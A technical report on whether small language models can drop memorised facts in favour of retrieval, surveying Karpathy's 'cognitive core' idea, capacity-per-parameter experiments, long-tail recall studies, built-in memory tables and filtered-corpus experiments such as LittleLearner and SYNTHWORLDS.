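# Small language models that look facts up: what their pretraining text needs to contain

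## What is being traded, and who proposes it

A language model is a computer program that calculates a probability for every possible next token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) in a passage, and it writes text by adding one token after another. For this, it needs skill with language and reasoning, such as making verbs agree with subjects and drawing conclusions that follow from premises. It also needs facts, such as the year of Dante's birth. A small model has little room for both, so some researchers propose using that room for language and reasoning and letting the model look facts up.

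### How facts get into a model

The room being traded is in the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the program multiplies and adds to turn text into a prediction. The largest models have on the order of a trillion of them. In this report, a small language model has about 1 to 3 billion. A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can state from its weights alone.

Pretraining starts with random weights and a corpus, a large body of text that is mostly web pages. A training program runs the model over the corpus and, at each token, computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. Afterwards, fine-tuning trains the model further on a far smaller set of chosen examples,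 often conversations, which turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions.

Models store facts in their weights because doing so lowers the penalty. *Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) uses the example that Dante Alighieri was born in May 1265. A model with good English can predict that a place or a date follows "born in", so it need not spread its probability over the whole dictionary, but it can't work out 1265 from grammar or logic. If it gives the right token a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is 6.9; at one in two, it is 0.69. To make that improvement, the model has to store something about Dante, and training rewards this in the same way as an improvement in grammar. A model with only a few billion weights runs out of space long before it has stored every such fact.

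### Looking a fact up instead

The other way to get the date into an answer is to put it in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it starts to write. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, automates this. An operator first builds an index by running a program that cuts a collection of documents into passages and records which words occur in each. When a question comes in, the system or the model turns it into a search query. A search program scores the passages against the query and returns the best few, which the system adds to the prompt before the model writes its answer.

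Ponkshe and colleagues indexed 134 million web documents. Their search program uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. The program takes the ten best passages and keeps only the sentences that overlap most with the query.

Suppose someone asks a small model what year Dante was born. If the model answers closed-book, with no supplied text, it can rely only on its weights. If the date came up often enough in pretraining, it will produce 1265. If not, it will probably still produce a year, because a year fits the pattern of the sentence, but it may be a wrong one such as 1256 or 1300. If the model answers open-book, with a passage about Dante's life in the prompt, it has to pick out the right number and copy it, so the question tests reading rather than memory.

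### The proposal

The name "cognitive core" comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's computer-vision team. He joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026, according to Yang's Chinese-language report *Karpathy Denies Leaving Anthropic* (2026). Karpathy described the idea before he named it, in a 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison copied to his blog. The post compared pretraining to a closed-book exam in which the candidate must recite arbitrary passages of the internet. Doing better is hard, he wrote, because demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. Models would therefore have to grow before they could shrink, because large models are needed to help rework that data into a better form.

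Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025) dates the post that spread the name to 27 June 2025. In the post, Karpathy described a race to build a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" and would run all the time on every personal computer. According to Envisioning's glossary entry *Cognitive Core* (2026), the model also handles images and sound as well as text, uses tools heavily to make up for what it does not store, and passes uncertain work to a larger model in the cloud when there is a connection.

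Karpathy gave the reasoning at more length in Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said pretraining does two unrelated things. It gives the model knowledge, and it develops general procedures, such as learning a pattern from examples in the prompt. "You don't need or want the knowledge," he said. He argued that because most internet text is junk, developers have to build very large models to compress it, and most of that compression is memorization. With a cleaned corpus, he said, a good core should be possible with about a billion parameters. A larger model would probably filter the text and then teach the smaller one.

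Patel thought a billion was too many. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion parameters, already outdid the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion, and asked why the shrinking should stop at a billion. Karpathy had no firm answer, only a feeling that a model needs at least a billion parameters to do anything interesting. He also said that "some basic curriculum needs to be there for knowledge," because a model that has to look everything up cannot think in its head. Others tend to leave out this concession when they repeat the idea. Karpathy's own version of the proposal therefore keeps common knowledge and drops esoteric knowledge, and the argument is partly about where to draw the line between them.

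Karpathy was also making a forecast when he spoke of a productive conversation with a billion-parameter model "in 20 years", and he offered no experiment. By March 2026, he was describing smaller models that keep the core and specialise in one kind of task, but he told the investor Sarah Guo that he had not seen much of this happening yet. Their conversation appears in Versolexis' *Andrej Karpathy on Code Agents, Autoresearch and the Loopy Era of AI*.

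Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described something similar a few weeks before Karpathy's 2025 post. Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world* (2025) quotes him on the "platonic ideal" of an AI system: "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with access to every tool imaginable and a trillion tokens of context (the text a model can hold in its prompt at one time). Altman said OpenAI was not about to ship this, and the memory it would need shows why. Patel mentions in the Karpathy interview that Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 320 petabytes. A tiny model would need much less per token, but the total would still be far more than any personal device has. In practice, small models have to search for text and work with a few passages.

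### The reasons for it

Running the model locally is the most tangible reason for keeping it small. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* (2025), software engineer Sean Goedecke calculates that a phone would need some thirty seconds per token to run a model with about 175 gigabytes of weights, because it has to move them in and out of memory for every token. Three billion parameters at 4 bits each take up 1.5 gigabytes and can stay in memory. Goedecke remarks that finding the most important email in an inbox doesn't require multiplying through the weights that hold the order of the Kings of England. On the rare occasion when someone needs that fact, a search summary takes far less computation. A model on the device also works offline and keeps private data there.

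*From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), by Hazy Research, a Stanford group that builds software for local AI, reports that local models can now answer most of the queries people send to personal assistants such as OpenClaw. Goedecke's 2025 judgment that models small enough for an ordinary phone or laptop were too weak to be useful is already out of date. But these are ordinary small models that keep whatever facts they learned in pretraining, so their success supports small models directly and models without facts only indirectly.

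A fact in the weights also stays as it was when training ended. Ponkshe and colleagues give this as a reason to keep facts in outside sources, which their owner can update without retraining the model. For example, if a company changes its refund policy, someone only has to edit one document.

Karpathy's own favourite reason, which is more speculative, is that memory gets in the way. He told Patel that people are bad at memorising, which forces them to look for general patterns, whereas a language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice in training and is probably distracted by everything it has stored. For example, while he was writing a small training program called nanochat, coding models kept suggesting a standard software component that he had deliberately replaced with his own, because they had seen the standard way so often.

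This story supports the proposal less well than it seems to. A habit of writing code misled those models, and that habit is much closer to skill than to encyclopedic knowledge. Taking names and dates out of a corpus would not change it.

A better argument for looking things up is that models use text in their context more accurately than what they stored in their weights. Karpathy calls what a model keeps from pretraining a "hazy recollection" and compares the text in its prompt to working memory. A model asked about a book will give a roughly right answer, and a much better one if the relevant chapter is in the prompt. Patel calculates that Llama 3's weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of its 15-trillion-token corpus, while the model uses 320 kilobytes for each token of context, some 35 million times as much. Storage space is only a loose measure of usable information, but the gap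 is large enough to support the argument even if the measure is far off.

### The doubt

Goedecke likes the idea but doubts that it will work, mainly because reasoning may need a lot of background knowledge. People learn a reasoning technique from concrete examples and can apply it generally only after practising it many times. The technique may continue to depend on those examples. If so, a developer who removes all knowledge of the examples also removes the ability to reason, and there is no "pure" reasoning to put in a small model.

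Karpathy's 2024 post makes a similar observation, that thinking and knowledge are mixed together. He thinks they are mixed in the training text, and that a good enough editor can separate them. Goedecke suspects that they are mixed in the skill itself, in which case rewriting the text won't help. Only experiments on what a training corpus has to keep can decide between these views.

Goedecke also worries that good reasoning may take many parameters. He cites research at Anthropic in which a small model had a recognisable internal pattern for "dog", while larger models also had patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". His other worry is that even a good small model may find few users, because a much larger one will always be better and people get used to the better one. He weighs these worries against how quickly small models have improved. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters,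 scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while a Gemma model from Google 58 times smaller scores about 65%. Since MMLU tests general knowledge as well as reasoning, the small model must have got better at holding facts too, or at guessing them. The comparison is encouraging for small models, but it doesn't show whether they could have done without the facts they hold.

### Earlier systems, and three claims to test

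Researchers were training models to draw on outside text well before anyone used the term "cognitive core". Google's REALM (2020) retrieves Wikipedia documents during pretraining. *LM-CORE* (2022) points out that REALM requires additional training for its retriever, the component that searches for documents. DeepMind's RETRO (2021) added a special layer that attends to retrieved text.

More recent work has taken up the small-model version directly. *Evolve* (2026), for instance, is a design in which a local model of 2 to 7 billion parameters contributes only language and reasoning, and an external store holds the facts. Whether such a design is a good trade depends on three claims, which people who like the idea often run together:

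1. Developers can leave facts out of a small model without harming its language and reasoning.
2. The model will use the passages in its prompt, even where they conflict with what it has memorised.
3. The whole system, search included, is at least as reliable as a model that remembers.

Goedecke doubts the claim about leaving facts out. Even if that claim is true, the system could fail, because a model given a passage may still answer from memory. Savkin, Goncharov and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *OCC-RAG* with a doctored passage about Charles de Gaulle, which ends by stating that he became the first US president in 2022. Asked who the first president was, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answers George Washington, which is true but ignores the passage. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answers Donald Trump, which is neither true nor in the passage. Their own 1.7-billion-parameter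 model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model both answer de Gaulle.

Savkin and colleagues count de Gaulle as the right answer because they are measuring grounding, or how closely an answer follows from the supplied text. Builders need this behaviour in a system whose facts are all stored outside the model, but it also means that the system's answers are only as accurate as its documents. Despite their name, the Optimal Cognitive Core models provide little evidence about leaving facts out of pretraining, because Savkin and colleagues started from Qwen3 models that had gone through ordinary pretraining and trained them not to rely on what they had memorized.

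The claim about reliability is the most demanding, because every step of the lookup can go wrong. The index may lack the fact, the query may miss it, or the model may misread the passage. If the search finds the right passage nine times in ten, and the model then reads it correctly nine times in ten, the user gets a right answer from the passage 81% of the time. A model that answers from memory has only one step. The system also has to decide when to search. Karpathy assumes that the small model will handle this, because "it knows that it doesn't know". *Evolve* treats small models as unreliable judges of what they know, and sends every factual question to the store. If that is right, a core without facts will have to search all the time, which Karpathy wanted his basic curriculum to prevent.

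An ordinary small model can also search the same index. It can then use the retrieved passages and fall back on its own memorized facts when the search finds nothing. A model without memorized facts has to outperform this combination.

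## Estimating how many facts fit in the weights

How much an ordinary small model gains from its own memory depends on how many facts that memory can hold, which researchers estimate in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking out one of eight equally likely answers takes three bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses the founding year of an institution as an example. Anyone can guess that the year falls between 1500 and today, which leaves about 500 candidates, and choosing among them takes about nine bits. Better training can't reduce this, because the model can't infer the year from anything else it knows.

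### Measuring capacity

Nobody knows how many bits of fact a real corpus contains, so it is hard to say what share a model has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by using a program to invent people. It gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun, chosen at random from lists of known length. Those lengths imply 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. The program then described each person in six sentences, with 50 possible wordings for each sentence, so that a model would learn the facts rather than one fixed paragraph.

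They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on these biographies alone. Afterwards they added up the training penalty on only the tokens that carry a fact. With the penalty expressed in bits, the calculation is roughly

bits per parameter = people × (47.6 − penalty per person) ÷ parameters,

plus a similar term for the names. A model that knows everyone has a penalty of zero and gets full credit. A model that guesses at random has a penalty of 47.6 and gets none. Once a model had met each fact 1,000 times, the best result was about 2 bits per parameter, whatever the model's depth or width, and no model exceeded 2.3. The models could also use what they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half, with some loss of accuracy in models that were right at the limit.

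Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity using random strings instead of facts. Each training example was 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have memorised them. Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of strings and converted the improvement over chance into bits. The total rose with the size of the set, then levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

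The results differ partly because the two teams counted different things. Morris and colleagues counted everything the weights hold about the training strings, including half-remembered strings that no user could get back by asking. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts that the models could give as answers. A builder wants facts that users can retrieve, so 2 bits per parameter is the better figure to use here. It isn't a universal constant, though. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the Morris procedure to random labels with another family of small models and gets about 0.8 bits per parameter. All these experiments used models well below a billion parameters, so applying any of the figures to a larger model is an extrapolation.

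### A worked example

A model with 1.7 billion parameters, the size of the one Savkin and colleagues built, holds 3.4 billion bits (425 megabytes) at 2 bits per parameter. If an average fact takes 40 bits, the model has room for 85 million facts. For comparison, researchers who replace facts with database lookups, a method covered later, have marked about 240 million fact spans (stretches of text that state a fact) in one Wikipedia corpus.

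The table gives the number of facts that fit, in millions, for several values of both quantities.

| Bits per parameter | Where the figure comes from | 20 bits per fact | 40 bits per fact | 80 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Allen-Zhu and Li, weights cut to 4 bits after training | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 100 times | 85 | 43 | 21 |
| 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li, each fact seen 1,000 times | 170 | 85 | 43 |
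| 3.6 | Morris and colleagues, random strings | 306 | 153 | 77 |

The figure of 40 bits per fact is an assumption, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. It is a fair guess for a fact whose answer is a name, since picking one name from the 160 million that Allen-Zhu and Li's program could generate takes 27 bits, and the model also has to store which question the name answers. It is far too high for facts with few possible answers. The facts in the invented biographies average about 8 bits each, and a founding year takes 9. All 240 million facts fit if the average fact takes less than about 14 bits.

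The 240 million is also an upper limit on the number of different facts, because an encyclopedia states many facts more than once. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, some 20.5 billion words, hold less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in 7 billion parameters. At that rate, Wikipedia's 4.5 billion words hold at most about 3 billion bits, which the 1.7-billion-parameter model could just about store, whereas 240 million facts at 40 bits each come to 9.6 billion bits. Neither total is based on a measurement of Wikipedia, so we can't tell from them whether a small model has room for an encyclopedia, though it has nowhere near enough room for the web.

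For a model on a phone, the top row of the table may be the most relevant, because a developer may have to round each weight to 4 bits to fit the model in memory. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded their models' weights to 8 bits after training, the models lost almost no capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity by about two-thirds, to 0.7 bits per parameter. They tried only one rounding method and think that training with 4-bit weights in mind might preserve more.

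### Facts that come up too rarely

Even if the weights have room for a fact, the fact must appear often enough in training for the model to learn it. The capacity Allen-Zhu and Li measured fell from 2 bits per parameter to 1 when each fact appeared only 100 times, even though the training text was clean. In another experiment, only an eighth of the training tokens came from the biographies the model was meant to learn. The rest described 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to memorize. With 100 exposures, the model stored about a twentieth as much of the useful material as it had without the other biographies. Even 1,000 exposures didn't quite make up the difference.

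Filling the same seven-eighths with many repetitions of just 1,000 people did the model no harm. The damage comes from the many details that each appear only once or twice, and much of the web fits that description. This is a good argument for removing long-tail facts from a corpus, but the experiment only shows that removing some facts helps a model store others. It didn't test reasoning.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) had already found a similar dependence on repetition in real text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, they took questions from TriviaQA, a set of short quiz questions, and counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of which city Dante was born in. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were around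 ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

Questions about obscure things might just be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran a causal test. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. It did about as well as the first on questions that had few, because the first model couldn't answer those either. The document counts are rough (in a hand check, about 60% of the documents counted as relevant bore on the question), but the retraining result is hard to explain unless the documents themselves improve accuracy.

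Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, 14,000 questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, and measured fame by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%. A GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on those questions when a search program added one Wikipedia paragraph to the smaller model's prompt.

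Kandpal and colleagues were somewhat kinder to size, since they found that larger BLOOM models did steadily better on rare questions. But the improvement was so slow that, by extrapolation, a model would need more than a quintillion parameters to match people who have the relevant text in front of them. (Their introduction puts the figure at a quadrillion, which is no more practical.)

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain why small models need so much repetition. They planted two made-up tasks in ordinary pretraining text, a comparison and a form of addition, with 100 arbitrary tokens standing in for numbers. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on this text. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them.

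In their account, each example of a rare task moves the weights a little in the right direction, but updates from common text push the same weights elsewhere before the next example arrives. A large model has enough spare weights to keep most of the progress, while a small one loses all of it each time. They checked this by holding the total number of examples fixed and delivering them in bunches up to 100 training steps apart. The models learned the task less well as the gaps grew longer.

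The planted tasks are skills rather than facts, so applying the result to birth dates is an inference, but forgetting should work in much the same way for both. A bigger concern for a builder is that a small model loses rare skills along with rare facts, by the same mechanism.

### What small models recall today

Recent open models follow the same pattern. Bojie Li's comparison, the widest, tests 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on about 1,300 closed-book questions about facts such as founding years and what particular computer scientists work on. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the score. The fitted line gives scores of about 24% at 1 billion parameters, 32% at 3 billion and 72% at a trillion.

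The steady slope is partly a product of the test's design. Li sorted the questions into seven levels by the size of the reference model that could answer them, so scores were bound to rise fairly steadily with model size. The easiest level consists of questions that a model with half a billion parameters answered correctly, and the next level consists of questions that required a model with 7.6 billion. A model with 1 to 3 billion parameters should therefore answer most of the first level, some of the second and very little beyond that.

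Li's other finding doesn't depend on the slope. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models of a given size scored only 0.13 points higher on factual recall per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. On benchmarks that reward skill, the number of parameters needed to reach a given score has halved about every three and a half months. If recall had improved at that rate, the monthly gain would have been 1.29 points. Better training has evidently fit more skill into each parameter but hardly any more facts. This supports Karpathy's view that the two are separable, at least in how much of each developers can fit into a model of a given size.

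*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain model with 4.1 billion parameters scored 33.0% on TriviaQA and 15.1% on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. The model is slightly too large to count as small here, but it was trained on only 262 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. A small model with longer training could do better.

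These numbers are a reason to prefer lookup. A model that memorises facts needs about ten times as many parameters for each further 16 points on Li's test, whereas an index needs only one more document for each missing fact, provided the search can find it.

### Tables built into the model

Besides its ordinary weights and the documents it searches, a model can keep facts in a built-in table. Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University built a large one called Engram. At each token, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers in the table, so the model doesn't need to search. Each row holds numbers learned in training. The model fetches the rows, filters them to reduce the effect of any that don't fit the context, and adds them to its running calculation at two of its 30 layers.

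The baseline for the Engram model was a mixture-of-experts model, in which only a few blocks of parameters run for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them per token and were trained on the same text, but the Engram model had 5.7 billion of its parameters in the table instead of the blocks. It scored 50.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 48.8% for the baseline, and nearly the same as the baseline on PopQA (19.4% compared with 19.2%). The gain was larger on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where it scored 55.9% compared with 50.9%.

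The Engram model's memory table helps reasoning more than recall, which is odd for a memory. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the layers the table frees for other work. An ordinary model spends about six layers working out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one particular person. If a table supplies the name early, the later layers can do something else. Consistent with this, the fifth layer of the Engram model resembles roughly the twelfth layer of the baseline. The table appears to store mostly names and set phrases, which would also explain why it helps so little with obscure facts.

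*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), from Apple, is aimed more directly at long-tail facts. It pairs a small core model, which always runs, with a bank of extra parameters arranged in four levels of 16, 256, 4,096 and 65,536 blocks. For any given text, the model fetches one block from each level. If all the blocks were the same size, those four would hold about 0.006% of the bank's parameters.

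Training changes a block only when the model fetches it, so a block at the deepest level gets few updates, and those come from similar texts. Common text can't overwrite the block between those updates, which avoids the forgetting that Huang and colleagues describe. Performance rose with the size of the bank in every configuration.

Both designs suit a small device, because most of the stored parameters can stay out of its fastest memory. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory and lost less than 3% in speed. But the tables contain numbers rather than text, so they have the same drawbacks as ordinary weights. A builder who wants current information or answers grounded in a source still needs documents.

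### What the freed space would hold

None of the capacity experiments measured reasoning, so they didn't test whether each fact left out of a model makes room for it. Bojie Li's framework suggests that it does, because it divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language that add up to the total, but that division is an assumption.

The space freed by removing facts from the pretraining text may not go to reasoning. In the simplified mathematical model behind Huang and colleagues' experiments, a network learns patterns in order of usefulness, which is how often a pattern occurs multiplied by how much error learning it removes. Without the facts, the network would learn the next most useful patterns, which in an unedited web corpus might be the layout of product pages or the stock phrases of press releases. For reasoning to come next, the text has to contain enough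 of it. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model a task more often might be a more efficient way to teach the task than making the model larger.

They also think memorising can help a model generalise, because a model that retains individual examples for longer has time to learn the rule behind them. This conflicts with Karpathy's idea that memory is mainly a distraction.

Engram's gain on BBH is the most encouraging result for people who want models to store fewer facts and reason better, because reasoning improved while the total number of parameters stayed the same. But Engram's training text kept all of its facts, and the model was more than ten times the size of the ones considered here, so the result doesn't show whether a small model would learn to reason as well from text without those facts.

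## Deciding what the training text must keep

Whether a small model can learn to reason without memorising facts depends on the text that remains after the facts are removed. Most pages mix several kinds of content. From a page about Dante, a model can learn grammar and the meanings of words. The page also relies on everyday knowledge, such as that people are born before they write books, and uses concepts such as exile and allegory. It states common facts that thousands of other pages repeat, such as that Dante wrote the *Divine Comedy*, and long-tail facts that few pages mention, such as which guild he joined.

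Developers can add three more kinds of text that are scarce on the web. Reasoning traces are worked solutions that show each step. Grounded question-answering examples pair a question with a passage and an answer that follows from the passage. Tool-use traces are transcripts in which a model calls a program, such as a search engine, and continues with the result.

For each of these eight kinds, a developer has to decide whether to keep it, reduce it or move it to an outside store. Nobody seems to have removed them one at a time from a small model's corpus, so the evidence comes from experiments with other aims and is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

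### Language and everyday knowledge

*Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) compares models of different sizes on three abilities: language (vocabulary, grammar and meaning), stating facts from memory, and answering from facts in the prompt. The larger half of the models outscores the smaller half by 39.5% on facts from memory, but by only 18.3% on language and 8.5% on facts in the prompt.

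Lookup suits small models because they lose much less when they read a fact than when they have to remember one. But language scores levelled off only at 5 to 7 billion parameters, so a model with 1 to 3 billion would still benefit from more room for language. Reading facts from the prompt also improved significantly between the smallest models and the mid-sized ones. This comparison of model sizes doesn't measure the effect of removing facts, but it gives no reason to cut back on text that teaches language.

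Everyday knowledge is hard to separate from word meaning. A model that has never learned that people carry umbrellas in the rain hasn't fully learned the word "umbrella". Moving such knowledge to an index would not help much, because passages that mention umbrellas rarely explain them, and a system can't run a search for every ordinary noun. Karpathy's "basic curriculum" presumably includes this knowledge. The closest thing to a test of his suggestion is a model whose corpus keeps roughly what young children learn and drops nearly everything else.

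### A corpus that stops at fifth grade

Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, built that corpus. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and tried to keep only what American schools teach from kindergarten to fifth grade (K–5), which children finish at about age 11. Their filter had five stages:

1. A program looked up the age at which people usually learn each word, and dropped any page in which more than 5% of the words come later than age 12.
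2. A fast classifier sorted the remaining pages by grade level. The team trained it on a sample that Google's Gemini model had labelled, because labelling the whole collection that way would have cost about $46 million.
3. A slower and more accurate classifier checked the roughly 266 million pages on which the first two stages agreed.
4. Pattern-matching rules removed pages with algebra, exponents, roots or calculus symbols.
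5. A final step removed pages containing words that are far more common in higher-grade text.

The team prioritized excluding advanced material over keeping elementary material. On 460 test passages with known grade levels, the filter passed nothing above fifth grade, but it also rejected about 65% of the K–5 passages. The filtered corpus contained 88 billion tokens.

Li, Zeller and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters from scratch on this corpus. Each had a baseline with the same architecture, number of tokens and training recipe that was trained on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu pages. The filter worked as intended, as the 5-billion-parameter model was much less accurate on *Jeopardy!* science questions beyond the K–5 curriculum than on those within it, while its baseline did about as well on both.

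Li, Zeller and colleagues measured reasoning with MathCAMPS, a set of generated maths questions that each match one item in the US school standards. On questions within the curriculum, the larger filtered models roughly matched their baselines, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model beat its baseline. They think the smallest model benefited because algebra and calculus were not competing for its limited capacity.

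Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that removing content helps a small model reason. But both models had the same token budget, and the baseline spent much of its budget on harder pages, so the filtered model also trained on far more elementary text. The gain could come from that extra training instead of freed capacity. Both explanations lead a builder to similar decisions, because removing one kind of text always makes room in the token budget for another.

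Outside the curriculum, the team tried three ways of raising the model's performance:

Increasing model size from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters somewhat improved scores on sixth- and seventh-grade questions, many of which are close to fifth-grade arithmetic. On eighth-grade questions, the filtered models scored near zero at all three sizes.

The team fine-tuned the 5-billion-parameter model on worked maths problems and reading-comprehension questions, then used reinforcement learning, which samples several answers to a question and makes the model more likely to give the correct ones. This clearly improved K–5 scores but helped only modestly beyond that level. Using questions from all grades for reinforcement learning worked no better than using K–5 questions alone. The baseline gained much more from the same training, so the gap between the two models widened.

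Putting three worked examples of the same type of problem in the prompt raised accuracy inside the curriculum from 34.0% to 36.8%, but beyond it accuracy barely changed, from 6.0% to 5.9%. Adding a short explanation of the method, in words a fifth-grader would know, had no effect.

More attempts didn't help much either. With 1,024 tries at each problem, the model's success rate flattened out well before the last try, and the gap to the baseline on eighth-grade problems remained. (The paper puts the filtered model's share of the baseline's successes at under half in one place and about two-thirds in another.)

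The model also gives no sign when a question is beyond it. It said that Schrödinger's cat is a cat with two faces, and that E = mc² is a mathematical constant and a Star Wars character. This would matter in a system that looks facts up, since Karpathy expects a cognitive core to know when it doesn't know. Leaving content out of the corpus did not produce that ability by itself. Li, Zeller and colleagues did not train the model to abstain, and they list retrieval as future work.

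### Why a concept is not like a birth date

These results don't refute the cognitive core, because the filter removed concepts, which Karpathy wants to keep. *SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) usefully distinguishes factual knowledge, which concerns a particular named thing, such as when Barack Obama was president, from domain-general knowledge, which does not, such as arithmetic, physical laws, or what an election is.

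A model can get a fact from a passage more easily than it can learn a procedure from one. To answer from a passage that gives Dante's birth year, it only has to copy the number. If a passage says that velocity is the derivative of position, a model that has never been trained on text about derivatives can copy the sentence but can't use it to calculate a speed. The passage would also have to teach the procedure, which *LittleLearner*'s explanations failed to do.

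Concepts also take up less of a model's capacity relative to how often it uses them. A date of birth helps predict text about one person, while the idea of exile helps with text about Dante, Napoleon and thousands of others. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) found a related pattern by estimating which pretraining documents most influenced a model's answers. For factual questions, the influential documents often contained the answer. For maths questions, they tended to show how to solve that type of problem, and the same documents influenced the answers to many such problems.

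A concept can make some facts unnecessary to store. When Bojie Li built his test of factual recall, he left AI researchers out of the questions about what scientists work on, because a model could guess their field from the conferences where they publish.

*LittleLearner* can't show how much of the damage came from losing concepts rather than names, because its filter drops whole pages. One discarded page was an invitation to Darwin Day events, which contains a famous name, a date and hardly any biology. A cleaner test would hide only the names, as placeholder training does.

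It would be too strong to say that a model can never learn a concept from a retrieved page. Small models are poor at learning from examples in the prompt, and Li, Zeller and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. The questions were also hard for models that had seen the material. In a side experiment with 2 billion parameters, the unfiltered baseline solved only 4.6% of the problems beyond fifth grade, compared with 1.1% for the filtered model. But a builder working with 1 to 3 billion parameters shouldn't count on a model learning this way, and should keep every concept and procedure the finished system will need.

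### What remembered names are still good for

If the training text keeps concepts but drops names, the model may still perform worse when it has to search. Gu and colleagues measured this effect by giving models two versions of the same world. They took a network of 161,000 facts from Wikidata, the database that supports Wikipedia, and had language models write more than 6,000 short articles from it. One version uses real names, while the other replaces every name consistently and shifts the dates. For example, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences and the links between articles are otherwise identical.

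They then wrote 1,200 questions for each version, each of which requires facts from two to four articles. An example from the real version asks who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. They define the knowledge advantage as

knowledge advantage = score in the real world − score in the invented world.

The table gives scores out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and for gpt-oss-20b, the smallest model tested. The scores measure how closely a model's answer matches the right one.

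| Condition | GPT-5-mini: real | invented | advantage | gpt-oss-20b: real | invented | advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 17.1 | 1.6 | 15.5 |
| One search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 41.0 | 20.2 | 20.8 |
| Repeated searches between reasoning steps | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 30.7 | 18.4 | 12.3 |
| The right documents supplied, among others | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 66.4 | 76.7 | −10.3 |

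A single search widened the advantage. Repeated searching narrowed it but left a good part of it. The smaller model scored lower with repeated searches than with one because it had trouble following the required format. When Gu and colleagues gave the models the right documents, the advantage disappeared, and both models did better in the invented world, probably because no memories interfered with their reading.

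So memory helped the models find documents but didn't help once they had them. The question about Ryan Reynolds, for example, doesn't mention Vancouver, so a search program that matches the question against articles may miss the one that contains the answer. A model that remembers where he was born can search for Vancouver directly, while a model that doesn't must first find his article, read it and search again. With one search, the top five results included 56.1% of the necessary documents in the real world and 45.0% in the invented one.

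A second task, which resembles the game of getting from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links, gave a similar result. When GPT-5-mini could see only the links on each page, it reached its target in 50.8% of attempts in the real world and 19.8% in the invented one. When it could also read the pages, these figures rose to 52.3% and 30.6%. In about half of its steps with links alone, its written reasoning mentioned a real-world name that it had not yet seen on any page, so it was using memory to guess where to look.

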